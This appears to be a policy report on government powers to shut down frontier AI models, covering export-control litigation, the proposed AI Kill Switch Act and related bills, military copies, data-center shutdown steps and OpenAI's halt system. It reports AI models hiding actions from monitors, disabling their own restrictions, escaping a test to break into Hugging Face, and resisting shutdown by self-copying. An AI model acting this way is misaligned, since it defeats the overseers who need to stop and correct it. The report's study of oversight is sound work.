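Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its product on Fable 5, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked the court to cancel the June order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Legion argues the government exceeded its powers under both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA.

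The central issue is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. The "deemed exports" rule treats a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as having exported it to that person's home country. But a user who types a question to Fable 5 never receives its weights or code. According to Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

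The department's best answer is to point to distillation, in which a competitor asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the responses. A foreign lab could obtain much of a model's ability that way without seeing the weights. The department's own rules on deemed exports weaken this answer, because they expressly exclude finished programs even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backward from a finished program to its source code.

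Lutnick's choice of rule could also be challenged. He cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to the citizens of every country. A judge could strike down the order on that ground alone and leave the larger issue undecided. The government can also argue that the case became moot when it lifted the controls. Because Congress exempted export control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agency actions, Legion has to show that the order went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it was unreasonable.

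A clear win for the government would confirm that it can cut off every foreign user of a hosted model in an evening. Labs would then have a strong incentive to verify their users' nationality, and the next such order might not lead to a full withdrawal. If the government lost, it could still control the weights, but Rozenshtein notes that a rule limited to weights would mainly affect labs' foreign employees. Neither ruling would decide whether officials can stop a training run, an agent that has escaped inside the United States, or a copy on a military network.

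## Proposed US shutdown laws and how they treat defense uses

Congress could give officials a shutdown power written for AI, instead of leaving them to improvise with export law. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is the most detailed proposal for a government shutdown order. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill has no exemption for defense, but its orders would go to companies, and a company may not control the copy of its model that a defense agency uses.

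### Which models and companies the Kill Switch Act covers

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), an AI system counts as "covered technology" if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Because the threshold is in dollars, the amount of computing needed to reach it rises as prices fall. If renting an advanced chip costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 23,000 chips running for 90 days. At $1 an hour, a developer could use twice as much computing before the law applied.

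A company is covered if it operates such a system, or a product that contains one, and lets others use it through a hosted service or programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have earned a combined total of at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. Taken literally, this revenue test misses new models. Fable 5, for example, earned nothing in 2025 because Anthropic released it in June 2026. The homeland security secretary could avoid this by treating all of a lab's models as one technology. The bill requires the secretary to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year.

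In deciding which companies to cover, the secretary would have to consider the need to include those whose work could advance AI for national security, including cybersecurity and chemical, biological or nuclear capabilities. Defense-related work is therefore a reason to include a company. The bill exempts only those that operate or offer a model purely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. In a CNBC interview reproduced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu said that open-weight models are also out of reach for now, because people can change them however they like after downloading them.

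### What would trigger an order

The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Interfering with a lawful instruction to shut a model down would qualify, as would a model concealing its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring system. Unintended behavior would qualify if it killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million in economic damage.

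The broadest trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if it causes no damage. The bill's examples include a model that changes its own safety restrictions, gets access to its own weights without permission, or disobeys instructions in a "high-stakes context", a term the bill does not define.

The bill excludes events during structured testing. This spares labs from reporting every experiment in which a model misbehaves, but it may also exclude the event that prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, using a model OpenAI had not released. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, a kind of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment,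 and that OpenAI's environment was no longer controlled once the models got out. That argument is reasonable, but the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define.

It is also doubtful that the bill would cover the case of Fable 5, which was withdrawn in June. A broad reading of "loss of control" might include a model that users can trick into breaking its developer's rules, but Amazon's researchers discovered the trick by testing. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) nevertheless presents the bill as an answer to both cases.

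*AI is already too powerful*, an opinion article by Lieu (2026), describes orders against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". The legislation Lieu introduced is narrower because it applies only after an incident has happened. Officials who found a serious flaw before it caused an incident would still have to rely on export law or persuasion.

### From the order to the courts

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. DHS would write the detailed rules within 90 days of enactment. It would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The bill does not mention stopping a training run, and Lieu told CNBC, "We don't slow down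 how they build their models."

A company would have 15 days to report an incident. The homeland security secretary, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order, but would not need their consent. The defense secretary would have no role. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance, on site if necessary, and report to Congress.

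If a company receives an order at noon on a Monday, it has until noon on Wednesday to ask the secretary to reconsider, and it must obey the order in the meantime. If it files at the deadline, the secretary has until the following Monday to decide, and the request is denied if the secretary doesn't respond by then. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. That limit doesn't apply to the court's ruling, and the same court took more than six months to decide Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. The order has no expiry date.

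Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million, in both cases after notice and a chance for a hearing. The higher penalty adds up to $7.3 billion a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion at the end of 2025, or about $55 million a day, so the maximum fine would have taken a little over a third of its revenue. A lab with annual revenue of $60 billion would lose 12 percent. A large lab could afford to defy DHS for a while, but the attorney general could also ask a judge to order compliance, and few companies would risk contempt of court.

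Another clause weakens the penalties. If a technical defect causes a violation and the company fixes it within 30 days of finding it, the violation does not count. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed on September 20, and the run continued for two and a half hours. If a similar defect delayed a government-ordered shutdown, the company might owe no penalty.

### One faulty model in two places

A hypothetical lab earned $2 billion from its models last year. It serves its main model to the public from rented data centers. An identical copy runs on a classified network, where a cloud company operates the servers and the lab has no access, as with Claude Gov. Nobody has been hurt, but the lab discovers that the public version, while managing deliveries for a customer, has been switching off some of its own restrictions and hiding this from the monitoring software.

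The concealment alone is a covered incident. The lab has 15 days to report it, but suppose it calls DHS that evening. On Tuesday the secretary orders the lab to stop inference, and it shuts off the public copies within hours. The classified copy has the same weights and presumably the same fault. Whether the order applies to that copy depends on who counts as a covered company.

The Pentagon almost certainly does not. It earns no revenue from the model, and it could also claim the exemption for non-commercial use.

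The lab is a covered entity. The bill would require it to be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include its model anywhere it runs. If so, the lab would need a remote off switch for any copy on a classified network. The Pentagon would be unlikely to welcome such a switch, since Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in March that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. DHS would more likely write its rules to cover only the copies a lab can control.

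The cloud company may be the most promising target. It operates the model and offers it as a hosted service, and it might well earn $500 million a year from selling access to the lab's models. If it does, DHS could order it to stop serving the model on the classified network too. The company's cleared employees may be able to do that in minutes, but their military customer would probably tell them not to.

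The Pentagon would have legal arguments as well. Congress has exempted national security systems from DHS's emergency cybersecurity directives, and a court might doubt that Congress meant to abandon that approach without saying so. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to demand continued service. That act protects companies from penalties for complying with its orders, and the Kill Switch Act does not settle which of two conflicting orders would prevail. The president would probably decide, since both secretaries answer to him.

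Even if an order could not stop the classified copy, it would help somewhat, because the lab would have to warn the copy's operators where practicable. The Pentagon would then know that another department considered the model dangerous enough to stop.

The bill would help much less if the fault first appeared on the classified network. The lab might never hear of it, so the 15-day reporting period would not begin, and the Pentagon would have no duty to tell DHS. The public could then go on using a model with the same fault.

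The order would be more likely to reach a military service if the lab runs that service itself, as OpenAI says it does. It would cover OpenAI's service for the Pentagon unless the secretary limited it to commercial customers, which the secretary could do because the bill calls for proportionate action.

### Other federal proposals

The AI Emergency Button Act, from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require developers to install a shutdown switch that they, not the government, control (Everett and Gold (2026), *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected (Touchberry (2026), *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Eight days later, Representative Thomas Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced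 a House bill with the same name and purpose (Targeted News Service (2026), *Kean Introduces AI Kill Switch Legislation*).

Leaving the kill switch with companies protects them from a vindictive government, but it relies on a lab to turn off a product that may earn it tens of millions of dollars a day. It would also be bad for the Pentagon. Kennedy said that anyone selling an advanced model in the United States would need a kill switch, but Anthropic defended itself in court this year by showing that it had no such switch on the Pentagon's copies. Unless the bill exempted military sales, a supplier in Anthropic's position might have to install one.

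Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report that Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill to let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, a power that would apply earlier than a shutdown order. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had published no text by mid-September. If "release" meant release to the public, a defense agency might still obtain a model blocked from public use.

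The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is mainly about oversight. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. An outline Trahan published on November 19 would instead keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal rules do, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no new bill text had followed. Better audits could warn officials of a danger earlier, but someone else would need the power to act on it.

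Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, go furthest with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported on September 23 that the bill would make the ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. The sponsors also want a temporary pause in advanced AI development. The public is less hostile to a pause than Congress appears to be, with half of American adults in favor in a poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier.

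An older bill by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would instead have the Energy Department evaluate advanced systems. It would fine companies at least $1 million a day for deploying one without taking part. The department has the country's best nuclear weapons scientists, but it is also a national security agency that uses AI in its own work.

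| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers action | What it leaves out | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Homeland security secretary | An incident that has already occurred | Testing, non-commercial use, open-weight models | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company's own judgment | Models not for sale, by Kennedy's description | Blocked in the Senate on September 16; introduced in the House on September 24 |
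| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | The government, subject to court challenge | A finding before release that a model is unsafe | Less capable models and probably those already released | No public text in mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Mainly auditors and regulators | Continuing duties to disclose and report | Apparently, shutdown orders | Revised outline on November 19 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through a new department | Work on superintelligence, or on advanced AI during the pause | Less advanced AI | Unveiled in September |
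| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Energy Department | Deployment without evaluation | Systems below its computing threshold | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656) | Pentagon officials | Conditions set in advance for each high-consequence use | Shutdowns of civilian systems | Sent to the Senate Armed Services Committee in June 2026 |

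Gillibrand's S. 4656 is the only one of these written for military copies, and it leaves the Pentagon in charge of them.

The Kill Switch Act seems to have the best prospects among the bills that let the government order a shutdown. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, shows more cosponsors joining in September and October. Nearly all are Democrats, but the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna signed on in mid-September. House Democrats elected Lieu as their caucus chair on November 18, and they will control the House from January. He wants to pass the bill before the current session ends on January 3, when every unfinished bill lapses.

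That leaves very little time. Kennedy thought a broader AI bill probably couldn't pass even after the midterms. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when the Associated Press asked members of Congress in September, those in both parties expected no legislation to advance. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

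### What the states can do

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to stop training and shut down every copy under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A narrower law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, but gives no official the power to order a shutdown. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so the Pentagon could in effect override it by contract.

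California's September 2026 order on AI and the November 18 recommendations are not legislation. The state legislature would presumably have to create any lasting power to shut down private companies' models, and Congress might override it.

A state could not shut down the Pentagon's copy of a model, because the Constitution does not let states regulate federal operations directly. But a state could require a lab to build a reliable off switch for its commercial service, and the lab might then use the same design for government customers who wanted one.

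### Objections to a government kill switch

Many of the Kill Switch Act's triggers are vague. Nearly every frontier model has at some point pursued a goal its developer did not intend, if only by cheating on a programming task. An official could decide whether to call this a loss of control, and the bill would give a court little basis for overruling the decision. The sponsors respond that the restrictions are graduated, so a small incident would lead to a small restriction. This addresses overreaction better than inaction, because the bill says the secretary "may" issue an order and would not require a reluctant official to act against a model the government valued.

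The same vagueness could help an administration punish a company it disliked, as Judge Lin found the government had punished Anthropic. Under the Kill Switch Act, an official with similar motives could shut down a company's entire service for a week before having to answer the company's petition. The bill's main protections are the report to Congress and review by the D.C. Circuit, which has already deferred to the Pentagon once.

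Lieu replies that the government already acts without such protections. In June, he writes, Washington used a trade law that had no risk thresholds and no options between inaction and "a shutdown felt around the world". This is a good argument for a statute, though the statute would not stop a future administration from using export controls instead. Congress could reduce the risk of misuse by making orders expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended them.

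Paul objected that Kennedy's bill was too broad. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He also mentioned search engines and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence first. Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* reports that he warned Congress could kill innovation by acting in haste. Kennedy rejected the committee because another study could cause further delay.

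Few medical products would meet Lieu and Moran's cost and revenue thresholds, which mostly answers Paul's question. But a doctor's prescription tool may run on a large lab's model, and would stop working if that model were shut down. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the same concern about business customers. The bill's provision for backup systems would help only if DHS turned it into a firm requirement and customers tested their backups. A military headquarters has the same problem as a hospital, but it has more influence in Washington.

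Lieu compares the power to product recalls, noting that the government already takes contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars off the market. The Food and Drug Administration can order a recall when food has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, and must offer the company a hearing within two days. Food companies therefore get a faster hearing than AI labs would, and food officials can act before anyone falls ill. Lieu's analogy supports changing the bill in both respects.

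The Kill Switch Act only partly answers Klaassen and Frazier's complaint that lawmakers' kill switch plans are unclear. It names the official who would give the order, which Kennedy's description of his bill does not. It is less clear about what an order would shut off, as the case of the classified copy shows, and least clear about when an order would be justified.

Some critics want stronger measures. On the day Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of state laws. The signatories included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), which also supports the Kill Switch Act. The two positions complement each other because an official with audit results depends less on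 a company's own report of an incident.

The switch also might not work. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models can resist being turned off by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that they have already tried all three. Such resistance would be grounds for an order under the bill, but the company receiving the order might no longer be able to carry it out.

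### Which design would withstand a defense agency's objection

The military would have the most difficulty blocking a shutdown of commercial copies under the Kill Switch Act. The defense secretary has no formal say, and the company must comply while any appeal is pending. A general who wanted the model kept running would have to persuade the homeland security secretary or the president. Under Kennedy's bill, the general could ask the company directly, and the company might want to keep its defense contracts. Under the Senate draft, the difficulty would depend on whether civilians or the military run the tests.

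None of the proposals is adequate for military copies. The Kill Switch Act doesn't mention them, but that would probably change if Congress seriously tried to pass it, because the Pentagon would ask for an exemption. A complete exemption would be the easiest concession to write, but it would be damaging because it would leave a known fault running on the networks where outsiders are least able to see it. Giving the defense secretary a veto over every order would be worse, because it could also block the shutdown of civilian copies.

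A better compromise would be to require agencies to stop or explain. After DHS ordered a halt, any agency running the same model would have, for example, 24 hours to switch off its copy or issue a waiver. An official outside the command using the model would have to sign the waiver, which would state the reasons for continuing, the extra safeguards and an expiration date. The classified version would go to the armed services and intelligence committees. Gillibrand's bill would provide the necessary preparation.

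The Pentagon's most reasonable objection is that it could lose the model during a battle. A waiver would let it keep using the model, but an official would have to take responsibility for that decision. The safety board for nuclear weapons plants works similarly, and energy secretaries accepted its formal recommendations for 20 years. The board has recently had trouble getting documents, which suggests that a waiver system would also need guaranteed access to the model's records. A president could still keep a model running by signing repeated waivers, but Congress would know about them.

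## How quickly a shutdown order could be carried out

The shutdown bills assume that someone can carry out the order once an official has signed it. A shutdown takes as long as people need to notice the danger, decide to act, find the machines, reach whoever controls them and stop the machines. OpenAI can now do the last step in 35 seconds for some of its own work, but the earlier steps can take days.

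### From one request to a whole building

If a freight company uses an AI agent to book trucks and the agent starts changing other firms' bookings, the company may be able to stop it without outside help. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch. Scribner reports that this product lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, the company's entire account, and that it blocks the credentials the agent needs for its task.

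If the freight company doesn't notice, the lab that supplies the model can close the company's account, block the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), or withdraw the model from every customer. The cloud company can switch off a chip, a server or a building. Network companies can cut the building's connections, and the electric utility can cut its power.

The freight company's own switch stops one agent, while cutting power to the building might also take a hospital's records offline, the kind of collateral damage that Feldgoise and colleagues warn about. The companies that can take the broadest actions also know the least about the problem. A utility can see how much electricity a data center uses but not what the computers are doing, so someone has to tell it about the emergency and convince it that the request is genuine.

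In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed that advanced chips run only with a valid license and stop when it expires. Officials could then shut the chips down by ending renewals, without having to find them first. If each license lasted 24 hours and renewals were staggered, the last chip would stop a day after renewals ended, and the average chip after 12 hours. Shorter licenses would work faster but would make every chip depend more heavily on the office that issues the licenses. An army would be reluctant to accept that dependence because an enemy could attack the office. The think tank acknowledges that existing versions of the technology need better protection against tampering, and that the countries with access to these chips would have to coordinate.

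### The Brown paper's six steps

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI as a ladder, with a power cut as the last resort.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | The developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and revoking of credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
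| 3. Shutdown of the model | The developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shutdown of the facility | The data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the owners of shared data centers | Many private companies have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
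| 6. Disconnection from the power grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The first two failures have already begun to appear. Colgan and colleagues cite signs from testing that agents may be able to get around monitoring, and cases of agents acquiring and using credentials without their operators' knowledge. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, describes a test in which the company ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitors ten times each. According to Scribner, the monitors never caught half of the attacks, caught only eight every time, and caught the other 12 some of the time.

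Colgan and colleagues argue that failures of the six steps are not independent, because a hostile system would try to make all six fail together. False monitoring data, for example, could keep the developer, the cloud provider and the data center operator from acting, since none of them would see a reason to. If the failures were independent and each step failed half the time, all six would fail in only one emergency out of 64.

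The paper covers only American legal authority over the places where US frontier models run for users. It leaves out international coordination, controls built into the models, and the general security of the power grid, and it offers a diagnosis and a research agenda instead of a proposal. The authors think officials would most want a power cut against a moderately dangerous system on hardware they can identify. They assume the agent could not quickly set itself up elsewhere, though they note that some agents seem able to. They consider a power cut unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Their doubts are more serious because they apply even when the agent stays where it is.

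If an AI had already spread around the world, governments would be left with much more drastic measures. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI built to fight the rogue system. A government could in principle attempt these alone and at short notice, but the first two would also disable much of what it was trying to protect.

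### Why a data center can outlast a power cut

Data centers are designed to keep operating when they lose grid power. Batteries take over almost immediately, and generators usually start within a minute or so. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

If a utility deliberately cut off a data center's electricity, the building's equipment would switch to backup power, as it does in a storm. On July 10, 2024, repeated faults on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers, together using about 1,500 megawatts, to switch to their own backup power almost at once, which left the grid operator with a large, unexpected surplus of electricity. The data centers stayed on backup power until their staff reconnected them by hand. Operators often store enough fuel for a day or more and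 can have more delivered, so officials might also have to stop the fuel trucks.

Some future data centers may have no grid connection to cut. *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026) cites data showing that by October 2026 developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centers, to avoid the long wait for a connection. Many of these plants will probably never be built. For any that are, no utility will be able to turn off the power, so officials will need the cooperation of whoever runs the generators.

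Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, meant mainly for fires, that disconnects both the equipment and its batteries. A technician in the room can use it to shut everything down in seconds, while a utility may need more than a day to achieve the same result, even with a lawful order. The practical difficulty is getting someone who is willing to press the button into the right room.

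### OpenAI's 35-second halt

A lab can stop work on its own machines without sending anyone to a data center. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including task attempts in reinforcement learning, model evaluations and data processing. The system stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. When a monitoring system flags a job to be stopped, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions instead of checking each one afresh.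 OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the system as part of the company's wider safety procedures. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, notes that the stop works even if researchers haven't written one into their own programs. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software fails closed, meaning that it refuses all requests until Control Room is working again.

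The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. The 35-second figure does not apply to ChatGPT or other public services, for which 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate ways to take models offline. It also does not apply to copies of a model on somebody else's computers. Stopping a model's output does not undo what an agent has already done.

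It is less clear whether the halt system covers use by OpenAI's own employees. Before releasing a model, the company lets staff use it for real work outside the isolated research environment. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI monitors all this use, but describes the halt system as part of its research infrastructure. A model at this stage could do more damage than one in a sealed test, so a published stopping time for internal use would be at least as useful as one for sealed tests.

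The 35 seconds start only after a person decides to stop the job or an automatic monitor triggers the stop. TechSpot reports that the September 20 escape lasted up to 168 minutes and that detection took at most 15 of them. OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If detection again took 15 minutes, the decision took the full 30 and the stop took 35 seconds, a similar escape would last just under 46 minutes.

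OpenAI also wants jobs to stop automatically when a monitor detects that a research model has reached the internet. Without the wait for a human decision, the same escape would last less than 16 minutes, and nearly all of that time would pass before the alert. Faster detection could then save minutes, compared with only seconds from further improvements to the switch.

Detection can take much longer than 15 minutes, and the people who receive an alert may not understand it. According to 日本時事新聞, an internal service that OpenAI's agents had been misusing became unstable and stopped on July 4, and the company opened a security response the next day. The attack on Hugging Face still happened a few days later. Scribner reports that OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was judging the new system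 against an incident it already understood.

### What governments have rehearsed

In July 2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face, researchers at RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government, studied preparedness for such an event. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The labs' safety frameworks took different approaches to escalation, and governments had no common way to analyze the risk. Detection relied mainly on the labs' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking.

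Somani and colleagues recommended that labs set out who must do what as an incident gets worse, practice this regularly, and prepare ways to contain a model quickly. They also said governments should consider mandatory incident reporting and keep better track of computing resources. Better tracking would also help officials find the machines in an emergency. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is one example of the clear procedures they wanted. The company also has its strongest models continually test whether they can get out of the research environment, 日本時事新聞 reports. This tests a model's containment but does not by itself test how people respond when a model gets out.

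Government exercises have mostly been discussions. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents, in which officials and companies talked through how they would share information and respond. RAND has since run a series of games called Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). Participants act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and recommend a response to an AI emergency. Such a game could expose a disagreement over whether to shut down a model, but not a practical problem such as an out-of-date emergency number for the data center.

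The labs with 2025 Pentagon awards also agreed to join officials in simulated crises, but the public does not know whether any have included a shutdown. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's February 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Being listed may bring money and staff, but it does not show that anyone has practiced a response.

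No government appears to have announced a drill in which officials stopped a running frontier model. A realistic drill would be easy to design. An inspector would choose a running copy of the model, tell the duty officer at 2 a.m. to stop it, and time each step until someone else confirmed that the copy had stopped.

### A model in a secure military data center

Many of the obstacles the Brown paper describes don't apply when the model runs at a secure military site. The Pentagon knows which buildings house its classified systems and needs no court order to act in them. US Cyber Command's network defense headquarters can direct any part of the Defense Department to disconnect a system. If the necessary people are on duty and agree, they could stop a model in minutes.

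A shutdown is also easier on a classified network because the network is already separate from the public internet. In a commercial data center, officials might have to call many companies to cut every connection. An agent on a classified network would have more difficulty reaching a hospital or a bank, but it might still reach many military computers, because some classified networks serve users around the world.

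Isolation and a chain of command do not guarantee a fast cleanup once something has spread through military networks. In 2008 a malicious program got into both classified and unclassified military systems. The Pentagon quickly banned flash drives, which had helped to spread the program, but took about 14 months to remove it from its computers. A frontier model should be easier to find, since a full copy needs specialized chips that most military computers don't have.

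Isolation also slows warnings, because a lab that discovers a fault in its public model has to reach someone with a clearance, who has to persuade someone with authority. If the fault first appears on the military network, the engineers who know the model best may not have permission to see the records.

Guards and clearances cause a similar delay by limiting who can enter the building and stop a model. Suppose a commander takes five minutes to decide on a shutdown, but the only on-call administrator with the necessary credentials lives 50 minutes away. The shutdown would take 55 minutes. Having a second qualified person on every shift would solve this, but it would also give more people the ability to disable a military system. The Pentagon would have to screen them carefully because an enemy would want to recruit one.

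Cutting grid power to a military base would be even less useful than cutting it to a commercial site. Since 2017, the Army has required its bases to be able to supply their critical missions with energy and water for at least 14 days without outside help. The armed forces also hold "black start" exercises, in which they disconnect a base from the grid to see whether its backup power works. These exercises are among the closest things to a rehearsal of the Brown paper's last step, but a base passes when its critical systems stay on. A commander who wanted to stop a model would therefore have to use the controls inside the site.

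Even switching off the right building might not stop the model. Cloud companies spread their services, including classified ones, over several data centers so that customers can keep working if one fails. If one building were shut down, the model's work could automatically move to another. An order would therefore need to stop the model's service at every site, which would also let the other military systems in those buildings keep running.

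The Pentagon would also have to decide whether a model should keep running when its halt system breaks. OpenAI's research system fails closed, meaning that the model stops. This is clearly the safer choice for research, where a false alarm wastes only time and money. On a military network, however, an enemy could disable the model by disabling the halt system, perhaps during an attack. If the model kept running, a dangerous agent could escape a shutdown by damaging the halt system. The Pentagon could choose differently for different uses, so that an agent writing software would stop by default while a model helping to warn of incoming missiles would continue until an officer turned it off by hand.

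## Other governments and the pressure of rivalry

Most governments have no authority over the companies that train frontier models or the data centers that run them. The European Union can take a model off its market, and Britain is still deciding what powers it wants. China could probably stop its own labs faster than any Western government could stop its own. But if an American lab's agent breaks into a computer in Berlin or Canberra, officials there depend on the lab or the US government to shut the agent down.

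### Europe's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and stricter rules for the most advanced ones. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026. An amendment in July, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay enforcement for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

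*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The amended act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems. A withdrawal keeps a system from reaching more customers. A recall can include disabling a system that customers already use, which makes it the closest thing in EU law to an emergency shutdown.

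A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. For a lab with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, equal to 30 days of the highest penalty in the American Kill Switch Act. The Digital Omnibus also put a single office in charge of both a lab's model and the products the lab builds on it, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, so officials could act on a chatbot without first getting 27 national regulators to agree.

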